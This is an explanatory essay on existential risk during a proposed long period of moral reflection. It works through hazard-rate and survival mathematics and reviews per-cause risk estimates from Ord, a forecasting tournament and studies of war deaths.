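# Existential risk during a long period of reflection on humanity's values

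## What a period of reflection is, and why its length matters

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which people would avoid irreversible choices while they work out what is valuable. Its best-known proponents, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, developed the idea at the University of Oxford. They want humanity's largest and most permanent decisions to rest on better moral judgement than anyone has today.

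One argument for a long reflection is that people today may be making serious moral errors. In a January 2018 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery because he thought some people needed slaves to live well (excerpted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as abominable. A civilisation that spread through space with such beliefs would take them along, perhaps permanently. Another argument comes from economics. The Global Priorities Institute (2019), an Oxford research centre, says in its research agenda that someone who faces an irreversible decision does better to wait if they will soon learn something relevant. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value.

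### Three stages

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that humanity must reach a place of safety soon. In his strategy, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, then reflects, and then sets about achieving its potential. Reaching security means getting through the dangers of the next few decades and building safeguards and institutions that keep later dangers small. MacAskill also wants extinction risk down to "basically zero" before the reflection starts.

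Space settlement is the standard example of a choice to postpone. MacAskill would also postpone any attempt to build civilisation in one particular direction, and he applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he discusses a future in which engineers have learned to make AI systems do what their owners want, and such systems run the economy. He told Perry (2018) that it would be "quite a reckless thing" to order those systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have correct answers, but he thinks the order would close off too many options. He would rather AI systems produced arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience that bear on ethics, while people keep the final judgement or hand it over very gradually.

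Ordinary life continues during a period of reflection. MacAskill hopes that humanity will have dealt with poverty and the other worst problems of the present along the way. He also regards some changes, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world and more empathy, as good on almost any moral view, so a reflecting society could pursue them freely.

It is less clear whether technological progress would also pause. MacAskill pictures a society with far more technological power than today's, and he does not ask it to stop inventing. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) describes a version in which everyone coordinates to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and before space colonisation. Such a halt demands much more than refraining from space colonisation, and it changes which dangers remain during the period of reflection.

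### The proposed lengths

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists four proposed lengths for the period: Ord's "centuries (or more)", "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, Dai's "thousands or millions of years", and MacAskill's figure of perhaps a million years, from his conversation with Perry.

These figures are not fully independent. The agenda cites MacAskill's January 2018 interview for the idea. Dai was listing a scenario others had proposed, and in the comments on his post he traced the lengths to the same interview. His own, more modest guess was that humanity will fairly likely need at least a hundred years. MacAskill's figure rose a hundredfold in 2018, from 10,000 years in January to a million in September.

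MacAskill reasons from how long the future could be and doesn't estimate how fast moral inquiry advances. By his figures, Earth will remain habitable for another 500 million to one billion years, and the stars will burn for about 100 trillion. A million years is 0.1% of a billion years. He compares the wait to the few minutes a person might at the very least spend thinking before choosing a career.

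Delay shrinks what humanity can reach, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A million years of waiting would then forfeit about one part in 5,000 of what humanity could ever reach, a loss worth accepting if the extra thought improves the outcome at all.

The length of a reflection matters mainly because each additional year carries a risk of existential catastrophe. A 1% risk per century is roughly one in 10,000 per year, which reduces humanity's expected potential about 500,000 times as much as the yearly loss of galaxies receding beyond our reach.

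### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Besides extinction, Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify even if it killed no one, while a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

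*Existential security* does not require zero risk. In Ord's example, if humanity brought the risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk can also be safe if it is small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

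The *hazard rate*, written *h*, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* is 0.1% per year, a civilisation that has avoided catastrophe until the year 2500 faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of it that year. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a period, such as a reflection lasting centuries.

*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Two countries that keep nuclear missiles on alert, for example, run some chance of accidental war every year. *Transition risk*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls step risk, is a one-off risk from moving to a new condition, such as activating the first AI system far more capable than any human. Waiting longer before the transition does not by itself add to this risk, and extra years of preparation may reduce it. A long reflection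 therefore increases state risk. Its effect on transition risk depends on which transitions humanity has already been through when the reflection starts, and in Dai's version AI has already arrived by then.

*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. For example, a world government might have its constitution enforced by AI systems that nobody could later alter. Ord describes existential catastrophes as ways of getting locked into a bad set of futures, but lock-in can also fix good or mediocre aims. *Settling values* is deliberate lock-in, in which people end the reflection by committing to aims that are hard to reverse.

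### Reflecting in safety and reflecting in danger

Debates about the dangers of a long reflection often confuse a reflection that begins after existential risk has become very low, as Ord and MacAskill propose, with one that takes place while risk is still high. The objection that a nuclear war could cut the deliberation short does not apply to their proposal, because the reflection they describe would not begin while nuclear war remained a serious threat.

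But values can also stay unsettled while risk is high. That is the situation today, and it would continue if humanity never became secure. It could also return after a period of safety if, for example, a treaty that had kept dangerous weapons in check for three centuries broke down. People in such a world might deliberate seriously and put off irreversible choices, much as the proponents recommend, but without the safety they assume.

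There are good reasons to take this possibility seriously. When Perry asked how probable the planned sequence was, MacAskill declined to give a number but said he thought it very unlikely. Robin Hanson and Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, object that reaching security would require irreversible choices. Lukas Gloor makes a related point about option value in an essay that MichaelA excerpts. He argues that if careful, open-minded altruists end up in control of the future, humanity has already avoided most of the bad outcomes. Much of the expected harm lies in futures where events pass a point of no return by accident and nobody gets to apply the results of long thought.

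Accumulated risk matters most if people are still reflecting on their values while existential risk remains high. Stocker reports that Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six. If it stayed at that level for ten centuries, the cumulative risk would be about 84%, and even a reflection at the short end of the proposed lengths would probably never finish. No proponent recommends a thousand years of deliberation under such conditions, but the three-stage plan does not cover the harder question of what people should do if the risk fails to fall.

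Even in the safe case, the problem returns if the period is long enough. A constant risk of 1% per century, which Ord calls an excellent start, adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years and makes survival over a million years practically impossible. To keep the cumulative risk of a 10,000-year reflection to about 1%, the hazard rate would have to average one in a million per year. For a million-year reflection, it would have to average one in a hundred million. Whether a risk counts as "very low" therefore depends on the length of the reflection, and a society safe enough for a few centuries of thought may be far from safe enough for MacAskill's larger figure. Ord's remedy is a risk that keeps falling. In his example, the risk shrinks by a tenth each century, so about two-thirds of the total future risk falls within the first thousand years, and after that the length of the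 reflection matters much less.

### What the right length depends on

How long it makes sense to wait depends on the yearly existential risk, how quickly deliberation improves the final choice, and how much is lost by choosing too early.

The only part of the yearly risk that counts against waiting is the *excess hazard*, which is the yearly risk during reflection minus the yearly risk that would remain if values had been settled. The risk from asteroids, for example, adds nothing to the excess hazard unless settling values would lead to better defences.

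Very little is known about how fast moral views would improve. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. The Global Priorities Institute lists the likelihood of such convergence as an open question, and warns that later generations may come to hold values that the people who deferred to them would reject. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and the present is a lucky draw, a thousand more years might undo the gains. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. That answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't establish whether the useful work would take one century or a hundred. Dai remarked that a hundred years did not seem very different, strategically, from thousands or millions.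 He may be right about the design of AI systems, which was his subject, but the difference is large for accumulated risk. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% per century, the total risk is 1% over one century and 63% over a hundred.

The loss from choosing too early depends on how good a hasty settlement could be. MacAskill considers a settlement that divides the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and lets people trade. He thinks this would turn out pretty well, but if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many of the owners might miss it. Dai grants a significant chance that a pretty good future requires little philosophical progress, but he thinks it unwise to count on that.

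The longest reflection worth its risk depends on the excess hazard and on how much value an early choice would secure. If settling now would end all further risk and secure nine-tenths of the value of a completed reflection, then with an excess hazard of 1% per century, waiting is better only if the reflection finishes within about 1,050 years. If settling now would secure only half of the value, the limit rises to about 6,900 years. With an excess hazard of one in six per century, the two limits fall to about 58 and 380 years. MacAskill's 10,000 years exceed all of these limits, so a reflection that long is the better choice only if the excess hazard is below 1% per century or an early choice would lose more than half of the value.

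## How small yearly risks add up over centuries

A civilisation completes a period of reflection only if it survives every year of it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The total risk is therefore about 63%, whereas adding the yearly risks would give 100%. Addition is a good approximation only when the total is small. Over ten years, for example, the risk is almost exactly 1%.

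### The survival formula

Multiplying year by year becomes awkward when the risk changes over time, so statisticians use a continuous version. Write *S(T)* for the probability of surviving to time *T*. Over any short interval, *S* shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the length of the interval. In symbols, *h* = −*S′*/*S*, where *S′* is the rate at which *S* changes. Since *S′*/*S* is also the rate of change of the logarithm of *S*, summing both sides from time 0 to time *T* gives

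*S(T)* = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h(t)* d*t*).

The integral, called the total hazard, is the area under the hazard rate curve. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. A total hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, a total of 1 leaves 37%, and a total of 3 leaves 5%. When the rate is constant, the total is the rate times the number of years, and the formula becomes *S(T)* = exp(−*hT*).

Chance of survival at three constant rates, chosen for illustration:

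| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 36.8% | 0.005% | effectively zero |

The same values recur along the diagonals because they depend only on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years. A reflection that lasts ten times as long is equally safe only if the yearly risk is a tenth as high.

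The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used the middle row's rate, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, when it weighed future costs and benefits. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that at this rate the chance of extinction within 5,000 years is 99.3%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The essay accepts a 90% chance of surviving one century as plausible, if depressing, but rejects the longer-run chances of survival as much too low. Anyone who agrees has to reject either the 0.1% rate or the assumption that it stays constant.

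If the yearly risk is constant, a society's chance of surviving the next stretch of time doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes in its summary of survival analysis that a constant rate is the only pattern of risk that is memoryless in this way. At 0.1% a year, a society starting a thousand-year reflection has a 90% chance of surviving the first century, and if it completes 900 years, it has the same chance of surviving the last.

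### The rate that a given length requires

For humanity to have a chance *S* of surviving *T* years, the yearly rate of existential catastrophe, *h*, must average no more than −ln *S* / *T*. For a 90% chance, the limit is about 0.105/*T*, which is about 0.01% a year for a thousand-year reflection and about one in ten million a year for a million-year reflection. A 99% chance requires rates about ten times lower.

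The same step converts Ord's estimate for the present century, one in six, into a yearly risk of −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.18%. If that rate persisted, humanity would have a 50% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for 380 years and about a 16% chance of avoiding it for 1,000. Raising the 1,000-year chance to 90% would require cutting the yearly risk to about one-seventeenth of that rate.

Removing a single danger rarely achieves a cut of that size, because the total risk comes from several sources. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) separates biological risk per century from all other risk and shows how much the other risk limits the benefit of reducing the biological part. Suppose, for illustration, that engineered disease accounted for half of the one-in-six hazard and that people eliminated it completely. The chance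 of surviving ten centuries would rise from 16% to 40%, but something else would still more likely than not destroy the reflecting society.

### Rates that fall or rise

If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the chance of surviving indefinitely can remain high. For example, suppose a hypothetical rate starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all future time is 0.002 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of survival stays near 87% however long the period lasts. Three-quarters of that hazard falls in the first century, which 90% of civilisations would survive. Those that do would face about a 4% risk in all the time that remains. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, only 14% of civilisations would survive a thousand years.

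How fast the yearly risk declines matters as much as its starting level. If the risk took 500 years to halve instead of 50, the total hazard would be ten times larger and the chance of long-run survival would drop to 24%.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner state that a civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if the total hazard is finite. They call this total "cumulative risk", though the phrase more often means the probability of a catastrophe. Medical statisticians know the same result from studies of patients. When the total hazard is finite, some patients never suffer the event being studied. Statisticians usually call this group the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age.

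A rate can fall towards zero and still fail this condition. Suppose it again starts at 0.2% but falls to half that level after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. The total hazard still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the chance of surviving is about 74% after a thousand years, 59% after ten thousand and 37% after a million. If the reflection is meant to finish at some point, the total hazard by then matters more than whether it would stay finite forever.

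A more practical problem is that the yearly risk may never fall below some minimum, perhaps because of a danger that nobody can remove. If a constant 0.001% a year is added to the rate that halves every 50 years, the chance of surviving a thousand years barely changes. Over 10,000 years, the addition lowers the chance of survival from 87% to 78%, and over a million years it leaves about one chance in 25,000. A society could therefore reduce its risk sharply for several centuries, see no sign of trouble, and still have no realistic chance of completing a million years of reflection.

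The yearly risk might also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which each of a number of actors can set off a technology that ends civilisation. With a constant number of actors, one version of the model gives a median lifetime of 600 years. If the number grows by 1% a year, the median drops to about 190 years, because by then compound growth has produced nearly seven times as many actors as at the start. Starting from a much safer position helps less than one might expect, since by the same arithmetic a median lifetime of 10,000 years would shrink to about 460. Few people would expect growth to stay steady over very long spans, and the paper's graph switches to dotted lines once the number of actors has grown a millionfold.

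Slower increases in the yearly risk of extinction do less damage, but they still add up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models economic growth driven by transformative AI. In one version of the model, the extinction rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year as consumption grows exponentially. With invented numbers, a rate that starts at 0.01% a year and rises steadily by 0.01 percentage points each century leaves a 55% chance of surviving a thousand years, compared with 90% if the rate stayed at 0.01%. In another version, the rate has a ceiling, so in the distant future the yearly risk is roughly constant at that ceiling.

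### When nobody knows the rate

The examples so far assume a known yearly risk. In practice, people are unsure how high the risk is, and the natural shortcut of averaging the possible values underestimates the chance of survival.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the evidence makes a constant risk of 0.1% a year and a constant risk of 0.001% a year equally likely. The chances of surviving a thousand years are 37% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower, which average to 68%. A civilisation that faced exactly the average rate, 0.0505% a year, would have only a 60% chance.

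The two answers differ because a civilisation can be destroyed only once. If the high rate is the true one, civilisation will probably have ended before the later centuries, so the risk in those centuries adds little to the total. Averaging the rates counts that later risk in full. The gap widens with time. Over 10,000 years, the correct chance of survival is 45%, while the average rate gives 0.6%.

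Martin Weitzman proved the corresponding result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He argues that when the right interest rate for the distant future is uncertain, one should average the discount factors (what a dollar at a given future date is worth today), not the rates. Discount factors shrink fastest in scenarios with high rates, so those scenarios soon contribute almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest rate considered possible. A discount factor has the same mathematical form as a survival probability, so the proof also applies to hazard rates. For hazard rates, the averaging step needs no economic argument because it is the ordinary way to combine probabilities across hypotheses. In the example with even odds, the effective hazard rate starts at 0.0505% a year, falls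 to about 0.028% after a thousand years, and approaches 0.001%.

Disagreement between experts has the same effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's yearly rate of 0.1% is too high by at least a factor of ten. Someone who found Stern's rate and a rate of 0.01% equally credible should average the chances of survival under each, which gives about 18% over 10,000 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4%, and Stern's rate alone gives less than one in 22,000.

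Wider uncertainty slows the decline further. Someone who considers every risk per century between 0 and 100% equally likely would put the chance of catastrophe in the first century at 1/2. If humanity survived that century, they would put the chance at 1/3 for the second, and if it survived again, at 1/4 for the third. Their estimate of the chance of surviving *n* centuries is therefore 1/(*n* + 1). That is about 9% for ten centuries, whereas a known risk of 1/2 per century would leave less than one chance in a thousand.

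Falling rates of this kind also appear in people's behaviour. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observes that people should discount a reward exponentially if the risk of losing it is known and constant, but that experimental subjects behave as if the risk fell as the delay grew.

#### What survivors may conclude

Surviving the thousand years gives a civilisation some evidence that its rate is the low one. If 1,000 civilisations had the high rate and 1,000 had the low one, about 368 of the first group and 990 of the second would survive. About 73% of these 1,358 survivors would have the low rate, so a survivor that began by considering the two rates equally likely should now assign the low rate a probability of about 73%.

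The risk has not fallen for any of the survivors. The other 27% still face 0.1% a year, but after surviving so long, they believe they are probably in the lucky group. If they relax their precautions as a result, their risk may rise.

Survivorship bias complicates the inference. No surviving civilisation has had a catastrophe that ended it, however high its true yearly risk. Dividing the number of such catastrophes by the number of years therefore gives an estimate of zero for all 1,358 survivors, including the 368 in serious danger. A sceptic might go further and argue that survival is no evidence at all, because nobody can observe their own extinction, and that the odds should therefore stay even.

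That stronger conclusion doesn't follow in this example. The people at the start of the period existed under both hypotheses, held even odds, and could work out in advance what they should believe if their civilisation lasted. The proportions among the survivors match what they would have worked out. But the correction to 73% is valid only if the odds were even before the thousand years began. Someone alive today who says "fifty-fifty" has usually taken into account that humanity is still here, so updating on past survival would count the same evidence twice. The problem is worse for inferences from the deep past, because nobody assigned odds before humans existed, and today's observers have to reconstruct them from a record that only survivors could have written.

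### Dangers that come only once

The general survival formula holds even if the risks in different centuries are not independent, because the hazard rate is conditional on survival so far and already includes any effect of earlier events. The familiar shortcut, which uses the same chance of survival for every century and multiplies these chances together, is correct only if surviving one century leaves the next century's risk unchanged.

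The chance of surviving one century may not be independent of what happened in earlier ones. A nuclear war that stopped short of an existential catastrophe could leave the survivors weaker and more exposed to the next disaster, or it could frighten them into disarmament. Centuries may also share an unknown cause of risk, as in the example of the two possible rates, where surviving the first century makes surviving the second more likely.

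Transition risks show most clearly why a yearly risk can't always be compounded over centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that treating superintelligent AI as a state risk exaggerates the long-run danger, because the risk may not persist after the transition. The essay adds that some suspected dangers may turn out not to exist, and quotes Talbot Page's remark that for such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial.'" If a technology is impossible, it will be impossible in every century, so more centuries do not add to the risk from it.

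Nobody can extrapolate a one-century risk estimate to later centuries without knowing which risks it includes. Suppose that half of the one-in-six hazard comes from a transition that humanity passes through this century, and that the other half persists. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 37%, compared with 16% if the whole hazard persists. This split is hypothetical, and according to the essay, some risk from AI might remain after the transition.

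### Cumulative risk and risk per period

Thorstad thinks advocates of reducing existential risk often mislead people, and perhaps themselves, by quoting cumulative risk when they should quote the risk per period. His main example comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagines one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation.

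Thorstad grants that this is not strictly false, but objects that the reduction only sounds small. For Bostrom's multiplication to work, the reduction has to apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that, if the risk is constant, it must be about 1.6 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. (The exact solution is nearer 1.8 in a million, which makes no difference to his point.) Many of the same advocates put the present risk at 15% to 20% per century, so achieving Bostrom's reduction would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000.

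He also argues that people alive now can do little about most of the cumulative risk. They may lower the risk in this century and perhaps in a few nearby ones, but he doubts that they can do much about the risk a thousand centuries from now. In the ten-century example, if people eliminated all existential risk in the present century and later centuries stayed at one in six, the chance of surviving the thousand years would rise only from 16% to 19%.

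When Eevee and Thorstad (2023) shared a blog version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers replied that the calculation depends on a constant rate of risk. Joe Benton thought it quite probable that humanity is in a short period of heightened risk, to be followed by a much longer, safer one. Dan Keys asked whether the figure of 1.6 in a million was meant as an average of ten million different numbers, and offered a two-stage alternative in which humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the overall chance by one in a hundred million then means raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01%, a modest improvement in a period that present people can influence.

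Thorstad answered that a constant rate can be a rough average when the risk does not vary much between centuries, and that anyone who expects the risk to fall steeply has to explain why it would do so while the number of powerful technologies keeps growing. Models are useful, he wrote, but "assignments of probability are not arguments". His complaint has some merit. When a reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* asked why the chance of something securing humanity's long-term survival should be 5% or 10% rather than 0.5% or 50%, its author replied that this was a subjective judgement.

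Thorstad's answer to Keys is half right on the mathematics. The average rate over a period determines the chance of surviving it, however much the rate varies from one century to the next. But the average depends on the length of the period. The rate that starts at 0.2% and halves every 50 years averages 0.11% a year over the first century and 0.0014% over 10,000 years, so the average over one period is a poor guide to the average over another.

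Uncertainty weakens Thorstad's calculation further. If someone gives only a 1% probability to a future in which the risk settles at one in a hundred million per century, and treats every other future as hopeless, they should still put the chance of surviving a billion years at about 0.9%. That is nearly a million times the chance he started from. To keep the overall chance as low as one in a hundred million, they would have to be almost certain that no such future is possible. Few arguments about the distant future justify that much confidence, and a constant rate is an especially strong assumption over ten million centuries.

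Thorstad's warning is harder to dismiss over the shorter spans proposed for a long reflection. Keeping the cumulative risk of a million-year reflection to 1% would require a risk per century more than a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. The generation that begins the reflection cannot achieve this alone. Thorstad describes reducing existential risk as a problem of coordination between generations, and in this case people would have to keep the risk low for ten thousand successive centuries.

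## Yearly risk from war, pandemics and natural disasters

To estimate whether a reflection of a given length would survive, we need a hazard rate, but nobody has measured one for most dangers. Humanity's long history provides evidence about natural disasters, but the published figures for nuclear war and engineered disease are mostly judgements about disasters that have never happened. Some figures are for human extinction, others for any existential catastrophe, and others for events that kill a set number of people, so two sources can give rates a thousand times apart without contradicting each other.

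### Natural causes

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have already lasted to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. This method doesn't require past human extinctions, of which there are none to count. It also doesn't rely on a list of known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, which may leave out one that scientists have yet to discover.

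Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly rate *μ* of extinction from all natural causes together, so the chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*μt*). Anatomically modern humans lived in Ethiopia about 200,000 years ago. The researchers conclude that *μ* is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because at that rate the species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until now. They conclude that it is probably below 1 in 87,000, a rate that would have given the species a one-in-ten chance. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable limit drops to 1 in 870,000.

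The one in ten is the chance that humanity would survive this long if the yearly rate were 1 in 87,000. It differs from the chance that the rate is that high, except for someone who initially thought every possible rate equally likely. Someone who initially thought low rates more likely should put the chance of a rate above 1 in 87,000 below 10%.

Survivorship bias could still make the inference unreliable, since only a species that lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step, such as the origin of language or writing, that a species must complete before it can study its past. In their simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the upper limits rise by less than a factor of two. A long history is still evidence of safety because, in a very dangerous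 world, the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so early and would look back on a short history.

The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then find that humanity had survived at least that long, however great the danger had been. The researchers consider this implausible, because it requires near-certainty that no human population could have developed much faster. Archaeologists have found artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

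Other evidence fits these limits. The highest cited fossil-based extinction rate for mammals is about one extinction per species every 560,000 years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once every six million years, and the giant lava eruptions that scientists link to mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's own estimate for all natural causes as one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. Over a 10,000-year reflection, that rate would mean a 1% risk from natural causes, while the probable upper limit of 1 in 87,000 per year would mean an 11% risk.

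The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and some may have grown. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limits are still useful for judging estimates of these dangers. For example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction from natural disease would mean that modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times higher than it was for our ancestors.

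The limits also apply only to extinction. Hunter-gatherers in South Africa survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, but they didn't depend on grain harvests or world trade. Estimates of how often volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once every 1.1 million years to once every 17,000 years. At the higher rate, there is a 44% chance of at least one such eruption during a 10,000-year reflection.

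### Ord's estimates by cause

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess at the probability of existential catastrophe from each cause over the next hundred years. His figures cover extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia. The yearly rates below come from applying the survival formula to these figures.

| Cause | Ord's chance in 100 years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
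| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |

Natural disasters, war and pandemics together pose an existential risk of about 0.035% a year, and engineered pandemics account for 97% of that. If this were the only danger and it stayed constant, a reflecting society would have a 70% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ord estimates a higher combined rate, 0.054% a year, for unforeseen risks and a mixed group that includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

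Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), thought even that margin was too narrow for this subject. If Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone is changed by a factor of three in either direction, the 70% becomes 34% or 88%.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said climate risk had fallen, because emissions had stayed well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He saw mixed changes in pandemic risk.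 Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic and risky research on pathogens continued. Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the originals to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

He also distinguished changes in the risk itself from changes in what people know about it. Lower emissions reduced climate risk, whereas the narrower range of warming estimates showed that the risk had always been smaller than people thought. A reflecting society could lose a real reduction in risk if it stopped working to maintain it.

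### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted accurately over periods of up to about two years, forecast dozens of events. Participants exchanged written arguments and could earn money by persuading others and by predicting what other participants would say. The organisers wanted to know whether debate would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

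In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gives a 20% chance that a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. Over the 78 years from 2022, the expert figures correspond to yearly rates of 0.29% for catastrophe and 0.08% for extinction, and the superforecaster figures to 0.12% and 0.013%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

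Participants who commented on the announcement suggested reasons for the stalemate. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to forecasts, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields, because half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, and that movement takes existential risk unusually seriously.

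The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median answer was about six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, but the tournament didn't measure it.

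When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, with superforecasters underestimating it more, and both had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The two groups were nearly equally accurate overall. Both did much better than the public, but the typical participant did no better than a rule that extended existing trends.

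The institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk. The results so far therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, or the reverse. Most of the resolved questions were about technology, such as the price of hydrogen, and people can be good at predicting these outcomes without knowing much about how civilisations end.

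### War

Large wars are rare, but too frequent to ignore. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new one began about every two years, and their death tolls had a heavy tail, meaning that above a certain size, a war ten times as deadly was about a third as frequent. He also found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

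Extending such a pattern to extinction gives a risk estimate that depends almost entirely on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that a war kills at least 3% of humanity, roughly the toll of the Second World War, once a century on average. A war that killed everyone would be 33 times as large. If frequency falls with the square root of size, close to what Clauset found, extinction from war has a yearly rate of 0.17%. If frequency falls in proportion to size, the rate is 0.03%, and if it falls with the square of size, 0.0009%. No past war is anywhere near large enough to show which rate is right.

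Vasco Grilo, a critic of high extinction estimates, thinks that extending the heavy tail greatly exaggerates the danger. A simple power law even gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. In *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* (2024), he fitted a range of other distributions to past war deaths and concluded that the yearly chance of extinction is astronomically low, far below one in a billion. His result shows that the historical record alone gives little reason to expect extinction from war, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that have hardly been used.

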